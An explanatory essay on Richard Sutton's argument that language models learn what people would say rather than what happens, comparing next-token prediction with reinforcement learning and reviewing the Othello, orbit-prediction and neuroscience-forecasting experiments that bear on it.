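# The objection that language models learn what people would say and not what happens

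## How do a language model and a reinforcement learner each learn?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which get most of their abilities from training on an enormous amount of human writing. Reinforcement learning is an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program tries actions, receives a number that measures how good the outcome was, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Developers now use both, often on the same system. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that a system trained on human text learns what people would say and not what happens. His objection depends on how each kind of training works, including what the program compares its output with.

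### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word but sometimes a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this with a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic that training can change are called weights, and large models have billions of them. The weights start out random, so an untrained model's probabilities are worthless.

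The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, and it consists of next-token prediction. The training program takes a document, feeds the model the opening, and looks up which token the writer put next. It then scores the model by the probability that the model had given to that token. The score, called the loss, is the average over all positions of minus the logarithm of that probability:

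loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t, N is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given everything before it". With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss at a position is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 100%, 0.69 nats if it gave 50%, and 4.61 nats if it gave 1%, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss than hesitant ones. After each batch of text, the program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. This is called gradient descent, and repeating it over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

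During training, the document supplies the correct next token at every position, whatever the model predicted. The prediction does not change the document, so the model's input at the next position is still only the writer's text. The model's output feeds back into its input only when somebody uses the model. It then picks a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next token.

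### From base model to chatbot

A base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since documents contain both. To make it useful, developers train it further. They usually begin with a simple form of imitation learning, in which people write good replies to many kinds of requests and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss, now computed only on the reply.

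In training on human preferences, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with that score as its reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training on the score alone can produce strange text that the reward model scores highly.

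Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check to set the reward, such as whether a final answer is correct or code passes a test. Developers rely on it heavily to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pretraining needs a lot of computing power and data, with examples from across the internet, while some later methods need a great deal of human labour for labelling. It also warns that the stages often overlap in practice, so the order above is a simplification. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same document, gains in capability come increasingly from training after pretraining.

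### The four parts of an agent

Barto and Sutton's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the field as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody shows the learner, or agent, which actions to take, so it has to try them to discover which ones bring reward. The agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and a reward. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) calls these three streams the agent's experience and proposes that all learning be based on them. Its ideal agent has no separate training period and, if it learns at all, learns at every time step.

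Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, proposed that such an agent has four internal parts, which he thinks psychology, control theory, economics and neuroscience already share under different names.

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in a given situation. A policy alone is enough to produce behaviour. A language model has a policy in this sense when it writes, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

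The value function estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation in the long run. This estimate is needed because reward often comes late. A chess player learns the result only at the end of the game, after perhaps forty moves of mixed quality. Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's contributions, deals with this by updating each estimate using the next estimate and any reward received in between. If an agent estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and then estimates it at 0.7, the value function raises its earlier estimate by a fraction of the difference, to 0.52 with a step size of 0.1. The policy also learns from the increase, becoming more likely to choose the move that led to the capture.

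Perception turns observations and past actions into a state, a summary of the agent's current situation. In a simple video game, the last four frames may be enough. A chess player's perception includes seeing the board as threats and pawn structure instead of thirty-two pieces on squares. How an agent should learn perception is the least settled part of the scheme, and Sutton and colleagues list it as an open research question.

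The transition model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The agent can use it to plan by considering possible actions without taking them, evaluating the predicted results with the value function, and adjusting the policy accordingly. The model need not be about physics or short steps. Sutton gave Patel the example of Patel's own knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton for their conversation.

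A reinforcement learner's transition model learns from everything the agent observes. The agent acts, sees what happens, and corrects its prediction, whether or not it received a reward. People who hear that a reinforcement learner "learns from reward" tend to miss this. A reward is one number per step, which would be too little information to teach an agent everything it needs to know about its surroundings. The model must also predict reward, which Sutton called "a small, crucial part of the whole model".

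He avoids the more familiar name "world model" for this component because, in his view, much of an agent's picture of the world is part of perception. Other writers use "world model" much more loosely, for any internal representation that supports correct predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adopts the stricter usage, in which a world model has to predict how the environment changes when the agent intervenes in it, and predicting tokens or pixels is not enough.

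### Two balls

To compare the two kinds of learning, suppose that many documents contain the question of which of two balls, one heavy and one light, lands first when someone drops both from the same height. The writer answers "the heavier" in 80% of these documents and "together" in the other 20%. Suppose also that each answer is a single token, and that nothing earlier in a document shows whether its writer knows the correct answer. These particular balls land together, as nearly as anyone can see or hear.

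Take the predictor first. If it gives "together" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.8 ln(1 − q) − 0.2 ln q

which is lowest at q = 0.2. The best predictor answers in the same proportions as the writers, and its loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50 nats. No amount of training on these documents brings the figure lower, because what remains is the writers' own disagreement. Now take a predictor that puts 99% on the truth. It does very well on the fifth of documents that say "together", but on the rest it pays 4.61 nats each time, and its average loss is 3.69. Gradient descent would move it away from the correct answer and back to 80/20.

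The other learner starts from the same 80/20 split, but it acts. On each trial it gives an answer, drops the balls, and receives a reward of 1 if they land as it said and 0 if they don't. Barto and Sutton describe a simple rule for a case like this. The learner keeps a preference number for each answer, from which it computes its probabilities. After a trial, the preference for the answer it gave changes by

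step size × (reward − average reward so far) × (1 − probability of that answer)

and, with only two answers, the other preference moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Let the step size be 0.1 and the average reward so far 0.2, which is what a learner earns by answering 80/20. If it says "the heavier", the reward of 0 falls below the average, and the probability of "together" creeps from 20% to 20.1%. If it says "together", the reward of 1 is well above the average, and the probability jumps to 22.1%. Either way it moves towards the truth. On average the push is proportional to q(1 − q), which is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the learner keeps going until it says "together" almost every time.

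| Probability of "together" | Average next-token loss (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 3.69 | 0.99 |

Learning by trial and error requires exploration. At q = 0.01 the push is weak, because a learner that rarely says "together" rarely finds out that saying it is rewarded. The predictor doesn't need to explore, because it receives the right token each time, whatever it favoured. Barto and Sutton call the predictor's kind of feedback instructive, because it gives the correct action, and the ball-dropper's evaluative, because it only grades the action taken. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, a set of lecture slides, Sutton places learning from labelled answers outside experience altogether: "it learns from special training data".

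The ball-dropper can also learn without any reward. If its transition model predicted two thuds and it hears only one, it can use the error to correct the model.

The later stages of language-model training change these numbers in different ways. If experts write the example answers and all of them write "together", the next-token loss will bring the model to the right answer because the experts gave it. Human preferences could instead push the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose that raters choose "the heavier" over "together" 80% of the time. A reward model fitted in the usual way will then score "the heavier" higher by 1.39 (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2), and reinforcement learning on that score will push the language model past 80% towards always saying "the heavier", unless the penalty for drifting prevents it. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the model on what the balls do only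 if the reward depends on how they fall. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), call rewards based on ratings like these "human prejudgement", because a person decides how good an action is without waiting for its consequences.

The predictor's target is the words a person wrote, while the ball-dropper's is how the balls land. If someone ties a small parachute to the lighter ball, the ball-dropper's reward changes on the next trial, but the predictor's loss on the old documents stays the same. If someone instead replaces the documents with ones by better-informed writers, the predictor's best answer changes, even though the balls fall as before.

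## What exactly is the objection, and who makes it?

Better-informed writers would have corrected the predictor in the example of the two balls, but Sutton's objection would apply even if every writer were right. In the interview that Patel published on 26 September 2025, Sutton argued that predicting text gives a system no goal and no way to find out what is true, so it cannot learn from what happens to it. He made the case in conversation, mostly in the first thirteen minutes, and its parts came out in no particular order. They fit together roughly like this:

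1. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.
2. Predicting tokens is not a goal, because a prediction changes nothing in the world.
3. A system without a goal has no right thing to say, so it has no ground truth.
4. A prior is an early belief about the truth, so a system without ground truth cannot have one.
5. When something unexpected happens to a model in use, the model does not change.
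6. A language model therefore cannot learn from experience.

### How the steps depend on each other

Patel opened by suggesting that a system could not imitate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a world model. Sutton disagreed, saying that people have a model of the world and the language model copies what those people say.

When Patel then suggested that the model's goal is next-token prediction, Sutton replied that the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next, which is true of pretraining. Sutton was relying on a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, which ties intelligence to the ability to achieve goals. On this view, a program without goals is only "a behaving system".

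Sutton's step from having no goal to having no ground truth is weaker than it sounds, because he described two kinds of ground truth. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so this kind needs a goal. But an agent can also predict what will happen next and check the prediction against what does, which needs no goal. The ball-dropper could learn this way from the sound of the balls. So the lack of a goal would not by itself leave a language model without ground truth. To reach that conclusion, Sutton also needs his first claim, that the model predicts people's words and not events.

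Sutton made the claim about priors in answer to Patel's main suggestion, that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts for later training to improve. He accepted that a reinforcement learner can use knowledge from people, since it can check that knowledge against reward. But he argued that a base model's probabilities are not beliefs about which action is good, so later evidence cannot confirm or correct them. The predictor's 20% for "together" is an accurate estimate of how often writers give that answer, not of how balls fall. Yet the ball-dropper started from the same 20% and improved on it. Whether such numbers count as a prior depends on whether a prior has to be a belief about the truth or only has to make learning easier.

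Patel pointed out that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next, and it will give a prediction. Sutton replied that the model would answer the question but would not change if the user then said something else. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly that, a prediction followed by an update based on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's action, what it should say, and not the world's response.

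They were describing different stages. During pretraining, an unlikely next token changes the model's weights. In use, the model writes the next token itself, and anything unexpected comes in the user's reply. The network can compute a probability for every word of that reply, but ordinary chatbot software doesn't score them or adjust the weights afterwards.

| Step | What it rests on | What it describes |
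|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts people's words, not events | How next-token prediction works | Pretraining, and later imitation of written replies |
| 2. No goal | How next-token prediction works; McCarthy's definition | The same |
| 3. No ground truth | Steps 1 and 2 | The same |
| 4. No prior | Step 3 | The base model as a starting point |
| 5. No change after a surprise | Weights that stay fixed in use | A model in use, however developers trained it |
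| 6. No learning from experience | Step 3 for training, step 5 for use | Both |

Sutton could give up the claim about priors and keep his conclusion, because nothing else in the argument depends on it. The claim about surprise is independent of the others. Even with a clear goal, a model would not learn in use if its weights stayed fixed. If its weights did change, it would still need a way to determine which changes were improvements.

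Reinforcement learning after pretraining is the strongest challenge to the claims about goals and ground truth. Patel argued that language models must have had the goal of getting problems right, since they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sutton partly agreed. He said a system can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof, because mathematics resembles planning with known rules, but in the physical world an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. He did not say how far this concession extends. Computer code, for instance, follows known rules when it runs, but whether it does what a customer wanted is a fact about the world.

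Sutton also argued that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes seal hunting in the Arctic as having so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

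He put the point better in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast. A child can be told that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can supply the muscle movements for saying it, so the child has to find them by trying. This is a good argument about children, but a language model outputs only tokens, and documents do supply examples of those. The comparison shows that children and language models learn differently, but leaves open how much a model can learn from documents.

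### Turing, McCarthy and three notes from 2001

Sutton does not think any of this is new. He told Patel that he sees himself as a classicist, and he credited the wish for a machine that learns from experience to Alan Turing, who expressed it in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. According to FutureLearn's online course page *Alan Turing and imitation*, Turing also wanted the machine to have contact with human beings so that it could "adapt itself to their standards". His idea of experience therefore included people, from whom a learner could pick up a good deal of human opinion.

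*John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (Sutton, 2020) quotes a longer form of the definition than Sutton gave in the interview: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "in the world" matter here because a low loss on a fixed set of documents might count as a goal of some kind, but it is hardly a goal in the world.

Sutton has not always been so strict about goals. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he answered that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that test, a base model midway through pretraining probably has no goal beyond the loss, and little would follow from saying it had one. But somebody watching a chatbot repair a program may well find it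 useful to think of the chatbot as trying to make the program work, in which case it would have a goal by the 2016 test, however it was trained.

The demand for ground truth goes back to three short notes that Sutton wrote within four days in November 2001. In the first, Sutton (2001) complained that researchers had forgotten the main goal of artificial intelligence, which was to make systems responsible for their own decisions. They were building programs that worked because the designers had understood the problem. In the last note, *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed a remedy based on the principle that a system can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself.

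Sutton's examples came from games. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, checked each candidate move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it could not check the formula it used to score those positions, which people had tuned by hand. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, used temporal-difference learning to improve its own scoring. Neither program had to learn what a move does, because the rules specify that. Outside games, Sutton wrote, people rarely know the results of their actions in advance. He gave the example of taking a bagel to Leslie's office without knowing whether she will be there.

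Sutton (2001) gives the clearest example, a robot with a visual chair detector. The detector connects the word "chair" to what the robot's camera receives, but if it goes wrong, a person has to notice. If the robot can also try to sit and measure whether it succeeded, it can find out for itself which objects it can sit on, and correct itself when the detector is wrong. A robot that recognises a "doorway" and then bumps into it needs the same kind of check.

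In 2001 Sutton criticized CYC, a huge database into which people typed common-sense facts, such as that birds have wings, because people had to find and fix every error in it. He told Sequoia Capital much the same about language models in 2026, saying that people work to make the knowledge correct in the later stages of training and then freeze it. The comparison is only partly fair, because nobody typed in a language model's knowledge fact by fact, and gradient descent corrects errors in predicting text automatically. But neither system can test its knowledge by acting on it, for example by trying to sit on a chair.

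Sutton's 2001 notes do not include the claim about priors. In them, he accepts that people can give a system knowledge as long as the system can check it, and he counts Deep Blue's search as a check. This fits his later concession about mathematics.

### The Era of Experience

In April 2025, five months before the interview, David Silver and Sutton published a calmer version of the objection as a chapter for the book *Designing an Intelligence*. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that play Go better than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

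The chapter divides recent artificial intelligence into three periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games such as backgammon, Go and StarCraft, where a program could simulate the rules and the reward was exact, but it did not carry over to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models gained enormous breadth by learning from text, but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton want the next era to combine that breadth with the ability to discover knowledge.

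They write that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, and that this data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. They call the slowdown in progress from human data alone demonstrable but offer no measurement of it. Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by working with a program that checks formal proofs.

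Silver and Sutton expect agents in the new era to differ from language models in four ways. One is that an agent would have a single stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot has short conversations and carries little from one to the next. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and diet over many months and adjust its advice to the results. It might recommend something with no immediate benefit because it helps later.

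The agent would also act on the world and observe it directly, whereas a chatbot mainly exchanges text with a user. The agent could operate a computer through the screen and keyboard, run code, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Silver and Sutton propose an agent whose rewards would come from the results of its actions, such as a student's exam marks, instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson plan. People could still be involved. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a result, while an expert who approves the recipe is guessing how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton add that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience is of people.

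Finally, the agent would plan and reason about its experience, but not necessarily as people do. In the chapter's thought experiment, an agent trained to imitate human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions and running experiments. An agent that only imitates people can't advance this way, so Silver and Sutton want agents to build a transition model and correct it as results come in.

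They also expect some dangers. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and reasoning in non-human terms may be harder to interpret. But they argue that people could correct a badly chosen reward over time, and that the time needed for experiments in the physical world may slow any runaway self-improvement.

The chapter is considerably milder than the interview. It says the move to experience "may have already started", even for language models, and that today's technology is a sufficient foundation if developers choose the right algorithms. It accepts that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities at a competent level, but argues that imitation alone probably won't go beyond those abilities in many important areas. This objection concerns how far language models can get, whereas in the interview Sutton denied that their training gives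 them any prior knowledge.

A footnote goes further and defines reinforcement learning as adapting by trial and error to reach a goal, by any means, including in-context learning from the environment's feedback. By that definition, a model that tries something, reads the error message and tries something else would be doing reinforcement learning, even though its weights stay the same. Five months later, when Patel pointed to models that change their approach halfway through a problem, Sutton did not count that as learning. Either the footnote was Silver's idea or Sutton was using a stricter standard in the interview. The claim that a model in use cannot learn is much harder to defend under the footnote's definition.

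### Levine's indirect brain scan

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, came to a related view by asking why predicting text has produced far more capable systems than predicting video. Video shows the physical world directly, so a system that learns to predict it ought to learn how the world works.

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (June 2025), Levine considers two explanations for the mind-like abilities of language models. The first is that the mind may get these abilities from the same simple training method, since a simple theory that predicts a great deal, such as Hooke's law for springs, is often right. The second is that language models skip the learning and copy the result. People worked out how to represent the world and then wrote things down, so Levine calls a model that predicts their writing "an incredibly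 indirect process for scanning human brains". The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall.

Levine explained the puzzle more concretely later that year in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of a window records far too much to predict, and a system could use its entire capacity on the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. With text, a person has already left out most of what people don't care about. This is a good reason for text to be easier to learn from, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because text would be a more convenient record of the world even if the mind and the language model learned in similar ways.

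Levine and Sutton also disagree about what the copying achieves. Sutton told Patel that imitating what people say is not really building a model of the world at all. Levine thinks language models have copied some of the representations people use to understand the world but lack the method people used to acquire them. His criticism is therefore compatible with language models knowing a lot.

Levine also builds on language models. Physical Intelligence's robots run on an adapted version of Gemma, an openly available Google model, with an added component that produces movements. Levine told Patel that the main benefit of recent artificial intelligence for robotics is prior knowledge. A language model can guess what happens to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, so a robot doesn't have to learn this by falling. Levine expects robots to improve on this knowledge through practice,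 and having a job to do should help by directing their attention to what matters. So he accepts much of Sutton's diagnosis but rejects Sutton's claim about priors.

### Patel's version

In early October 2025, about a week after the interview, Patel made the strongest case he could for Sutton's position in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He leaves out Sutton's claims about goals and priors and concentrates on waste instead. He argues that most of the computing power a language model uses in its lifetime goes into running it for users, and that it learns nothing from this. Even in training it learns slowly, from the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. It also learns from human data, which is hard to increase.

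This version has one clear advantage over the original, since it also covers reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Patel notes that people still design the tasks and checks in that training to teach particular skills, so the model isn't exploring the world on its own initiative. But the conclusion is weaker, because waste is a reason to expect that something better will replace language models and doesn't show that they cannot learn from experience. Patel himself wasn't persuaded. He thinks a model of what people say can help a system learn what happens, and that whether to call it a world model is mostly a question of words.

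### The companies in 2026

Silver now has a company called Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton has one called Oak Lab. Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, another of his former students, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton and Javed told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody could teach an agent everything in advance. Their most concrete aim is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

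Javed admitted that this is impossible with present technology, but said it might be possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported him with a calculation. If computing per watt doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. The arithmetic is right for ten years, but five years would bring only a tenfold improvement. The calculation also assumes that a 2,000-watt version is possible now. Javed believes it is, with the right algorithms, but neither he nor Sutton demonstrated it.

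Sutton was more generous to language models on the podcast than he had been with Patel. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but objected to people presenting them as the whole of intelligence. He said skilful use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no basis for the figure, and it is best read as meaning that most of the work remains. He thinks the most neglected ability is learning a transition model and then planning with it. He told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of this, though he allowed that somebody might find one. His own chapter with Silver cites one, Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned a model of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and planned with it. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that also discover their own abstractions, meaning the larger units people plan in, such as taking a flight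 to another city.

The founders have also changed their position on prior knowledge. Sutton said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it and learning "should be friends", although in his experience researchers who start with human knowledge become attached to it and neglect learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that his only big disagreement with them is that the models stop learning afterwards. But he does not think Oak Lab could take an existing language model and make it resume learning. Oak Lab's methods adjust how fast each weight changes, and a network has to learn those speeds while it learns everything else, so Oak Lab would have to train a new foundation model from scratch.

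## Does learning to predict text teach a model facts about the world?

Sutton's first claim, that a language model predicts people's words and not events, fits the example of the two balls because most of the writers were wrong. Suppose instead that the documents are laboratory notebooks, whose writers drop the balls and record how they landed. If every notebook has "together" at that point, a predictor that gives that word a probability of 20% has an average loss of 1.61 nats there, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training on the notebooks therefore moves the predictor to the right answer, even though it does no experiment itself.

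### Text as a record of events

A lot of text resembles the notebooks. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, pointed out that the internet contains the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day. He argued that predicting such text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a document might list the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but the predictor sees the product first and would have to factor it, which is far harder. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to manage this with large primes, but he uses the example to show that training can reward abilities beyond those of the writers.

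He credits a shorter version to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Sutskever defended the idea in a 2023 interview with Patel and rejected the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. In Metacast's transcript, he says that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of the token".

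Much depends on how well the model predicts. Both arguments describe what would lower the loss, but a reader of Yudkowsky's post conceded that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. As a rough example, one token in a 300-token summary of an experiment, "increased" or "decreased", might give the result. A model that can only guess has a loss of 0.69 nats at that token. If knowing the science lets it predict the result with 80% confidence, and it is right 80% of the time, its average loss there falls to 0.50. That is a reduction of 0.19 nats, or about 0.0006 per token over the whole summary. Training rewards the model for knowing the science, but it rewards grammar and stock phrases much more.

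### What writers leave out

People also choose what to write down. Suppose that a type of treatment works in 30 out of 100 trials, and that researchers publish every success but only one failure in five. The journals then contain 30 successes and 14 failures, so a model that predicts journal articles as well as possible gives "effective" a probability of 68%. Training on more articles selected in the same way won't bring this down to 30%, just as more documents did not help with the two balls. Selection also has benefits, and Levine gives it as the reason that text is easier to learn from than video.

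Writers interpret events as well as choosing which ones to report. A journalist who writes that shares fell on fears of a war is reporting an event and guessing at its cause, and the training loss scores the model's predictions of both parts in the same way. A model that predicts financial news well may have learned when shares fall, what journalists usually blame, or both.

These problems don't show that a model learns only about writers. If a public register lists all 100 trials, the best predictor gives "effective" a probability of 30% in the register and 68% in the journals. It has then learned facts about both the treatment and publishing. The figure a user gets depends on the kind of document the model is continuing, and pretraining alone does not favour the figure that would help a patient.

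### A board game without a board

Researchers have tested whether predictors learn about the reality behind a text by training small models on artificial "languages" where that reality is fully known. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022 in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict the next move from lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the position of the discs from the numbers inside the model, and it largely succeeded. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. This is good evidence that the model had a representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

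Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were less convinced by probes, because a probe may find several different descriptions of a game in the same model without showing which one the model relies on. They therefore tested which assumptions guide a model when it learns something new. They first trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, after which each network's top-ranked next move was legal more than 99% of the time. Then they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other games. They did this 100 times with different labels. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to two games that have reached the same position, and should not systematically confuse different positions.

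The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer that had never seen a game of Othello before the labelled examples scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures. Most of the networks' confusion followed a pattern, with two positions more likely to be mixed up if both allowed the same next moves. Such positions call for the same prediction.

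In the same study, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to identify whether black or white had more discs on the board. A transformer pretrained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. The pretrained transformer also did better on two other questions about the position. Predicting moves had therefore taught it a lot about the board, although it didn't use the board when learning a hundred arbitrary labels.

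### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects on Earth. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits would also learn about this force. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn a position into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token.

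The model predicted a planet's next position very well. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to give the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, but the model's answers for the remaining points were poor.

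In a larger version of the test, they trained the model on forces from about 9,000 solar systems and then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The data were not to blame, because a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

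Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to engineering choices. The model starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. They found that the trained model had learned the order of the bins only roughly. Because it couldn't measure distances, it couldn't find a law that depends on them. They gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. At first, errors built up from step to step until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding small random errors to the past positions during training fixed this by teaching the models to recover from their own mistakes.

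Even then, what the model learned depended on how many past positions it could see. Liu and colleagues used probes to look for the force and the measurements of the ellipse. In the table, 1 means the probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is fairly simple. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

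next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees only two positions has to work out the last term, so it has to learn the force. A model that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The second method also gave better predictions, since an error in one position matters less among a hundred.

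Liu and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can discover forces from orbits, but they strengthen the 2025 study's more general warning that a model can predict extremely well without finding the law that people consider the real explanation. Improving a model's predictions may even move it further from that law. Their simulation was easier than the original, with a sun of fixed strength and a single time step. They also relied on probes, a method that Vafa and colleagues had set out to improve on.

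Neither experiment supports Sutton's claim that language models learn what people would say, because no person wrote the data. Every token gave the true position of a simulated planet, and the model still didn't learn the law of gravity. Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses is also about the world, not about what astronomers would say. But the ellipse alone doesn't let us predict new situations, such as the path of a planet that something has knocked off course.

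Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, but didn't tell it that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' answers for the other positions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law on request, so text had taught them the law, but they failed to recognise it in unlabelled numbers. This is weak evidence about language models, because the test covered only five solar systems and the models' makers have since replaced them.

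### Predicting results before reading them

A more direct test is whether a model can predict scientific results it hasn't read. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists two versions of a recent study's summary, one genuine and one with the result changed, and asked them to pick the genuine one. For the language models, they checked which version the model assigned a higher probability, using the same calculation as in pretraining. On average, the models did better than the neuroscientists.

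This evidence is old by the field's standards, but it is unusually relevant to Sutton's claim because the models had no search tools and the test used only the probabilities they assigned to text. The test shares one weakness with the invented drug trials. All the genuine summaries came from published studies, so a model could gain something from knowing which results neuroscientists like to publish. But that knowledge would help the neuroscientists too, and it is hard to see how either group could do well without knowing something about brains.

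Forecasting tournaments avoid this weakness, because the model answers before anyone has written about the outcome. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares two forecasters by taking 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. Pretraining scores a model in much the same way, but uses the probability it gave to the writer's next word. In a tournament, an AI system gets no credit for predicting what people will say about an event unless those people turn out to be right.

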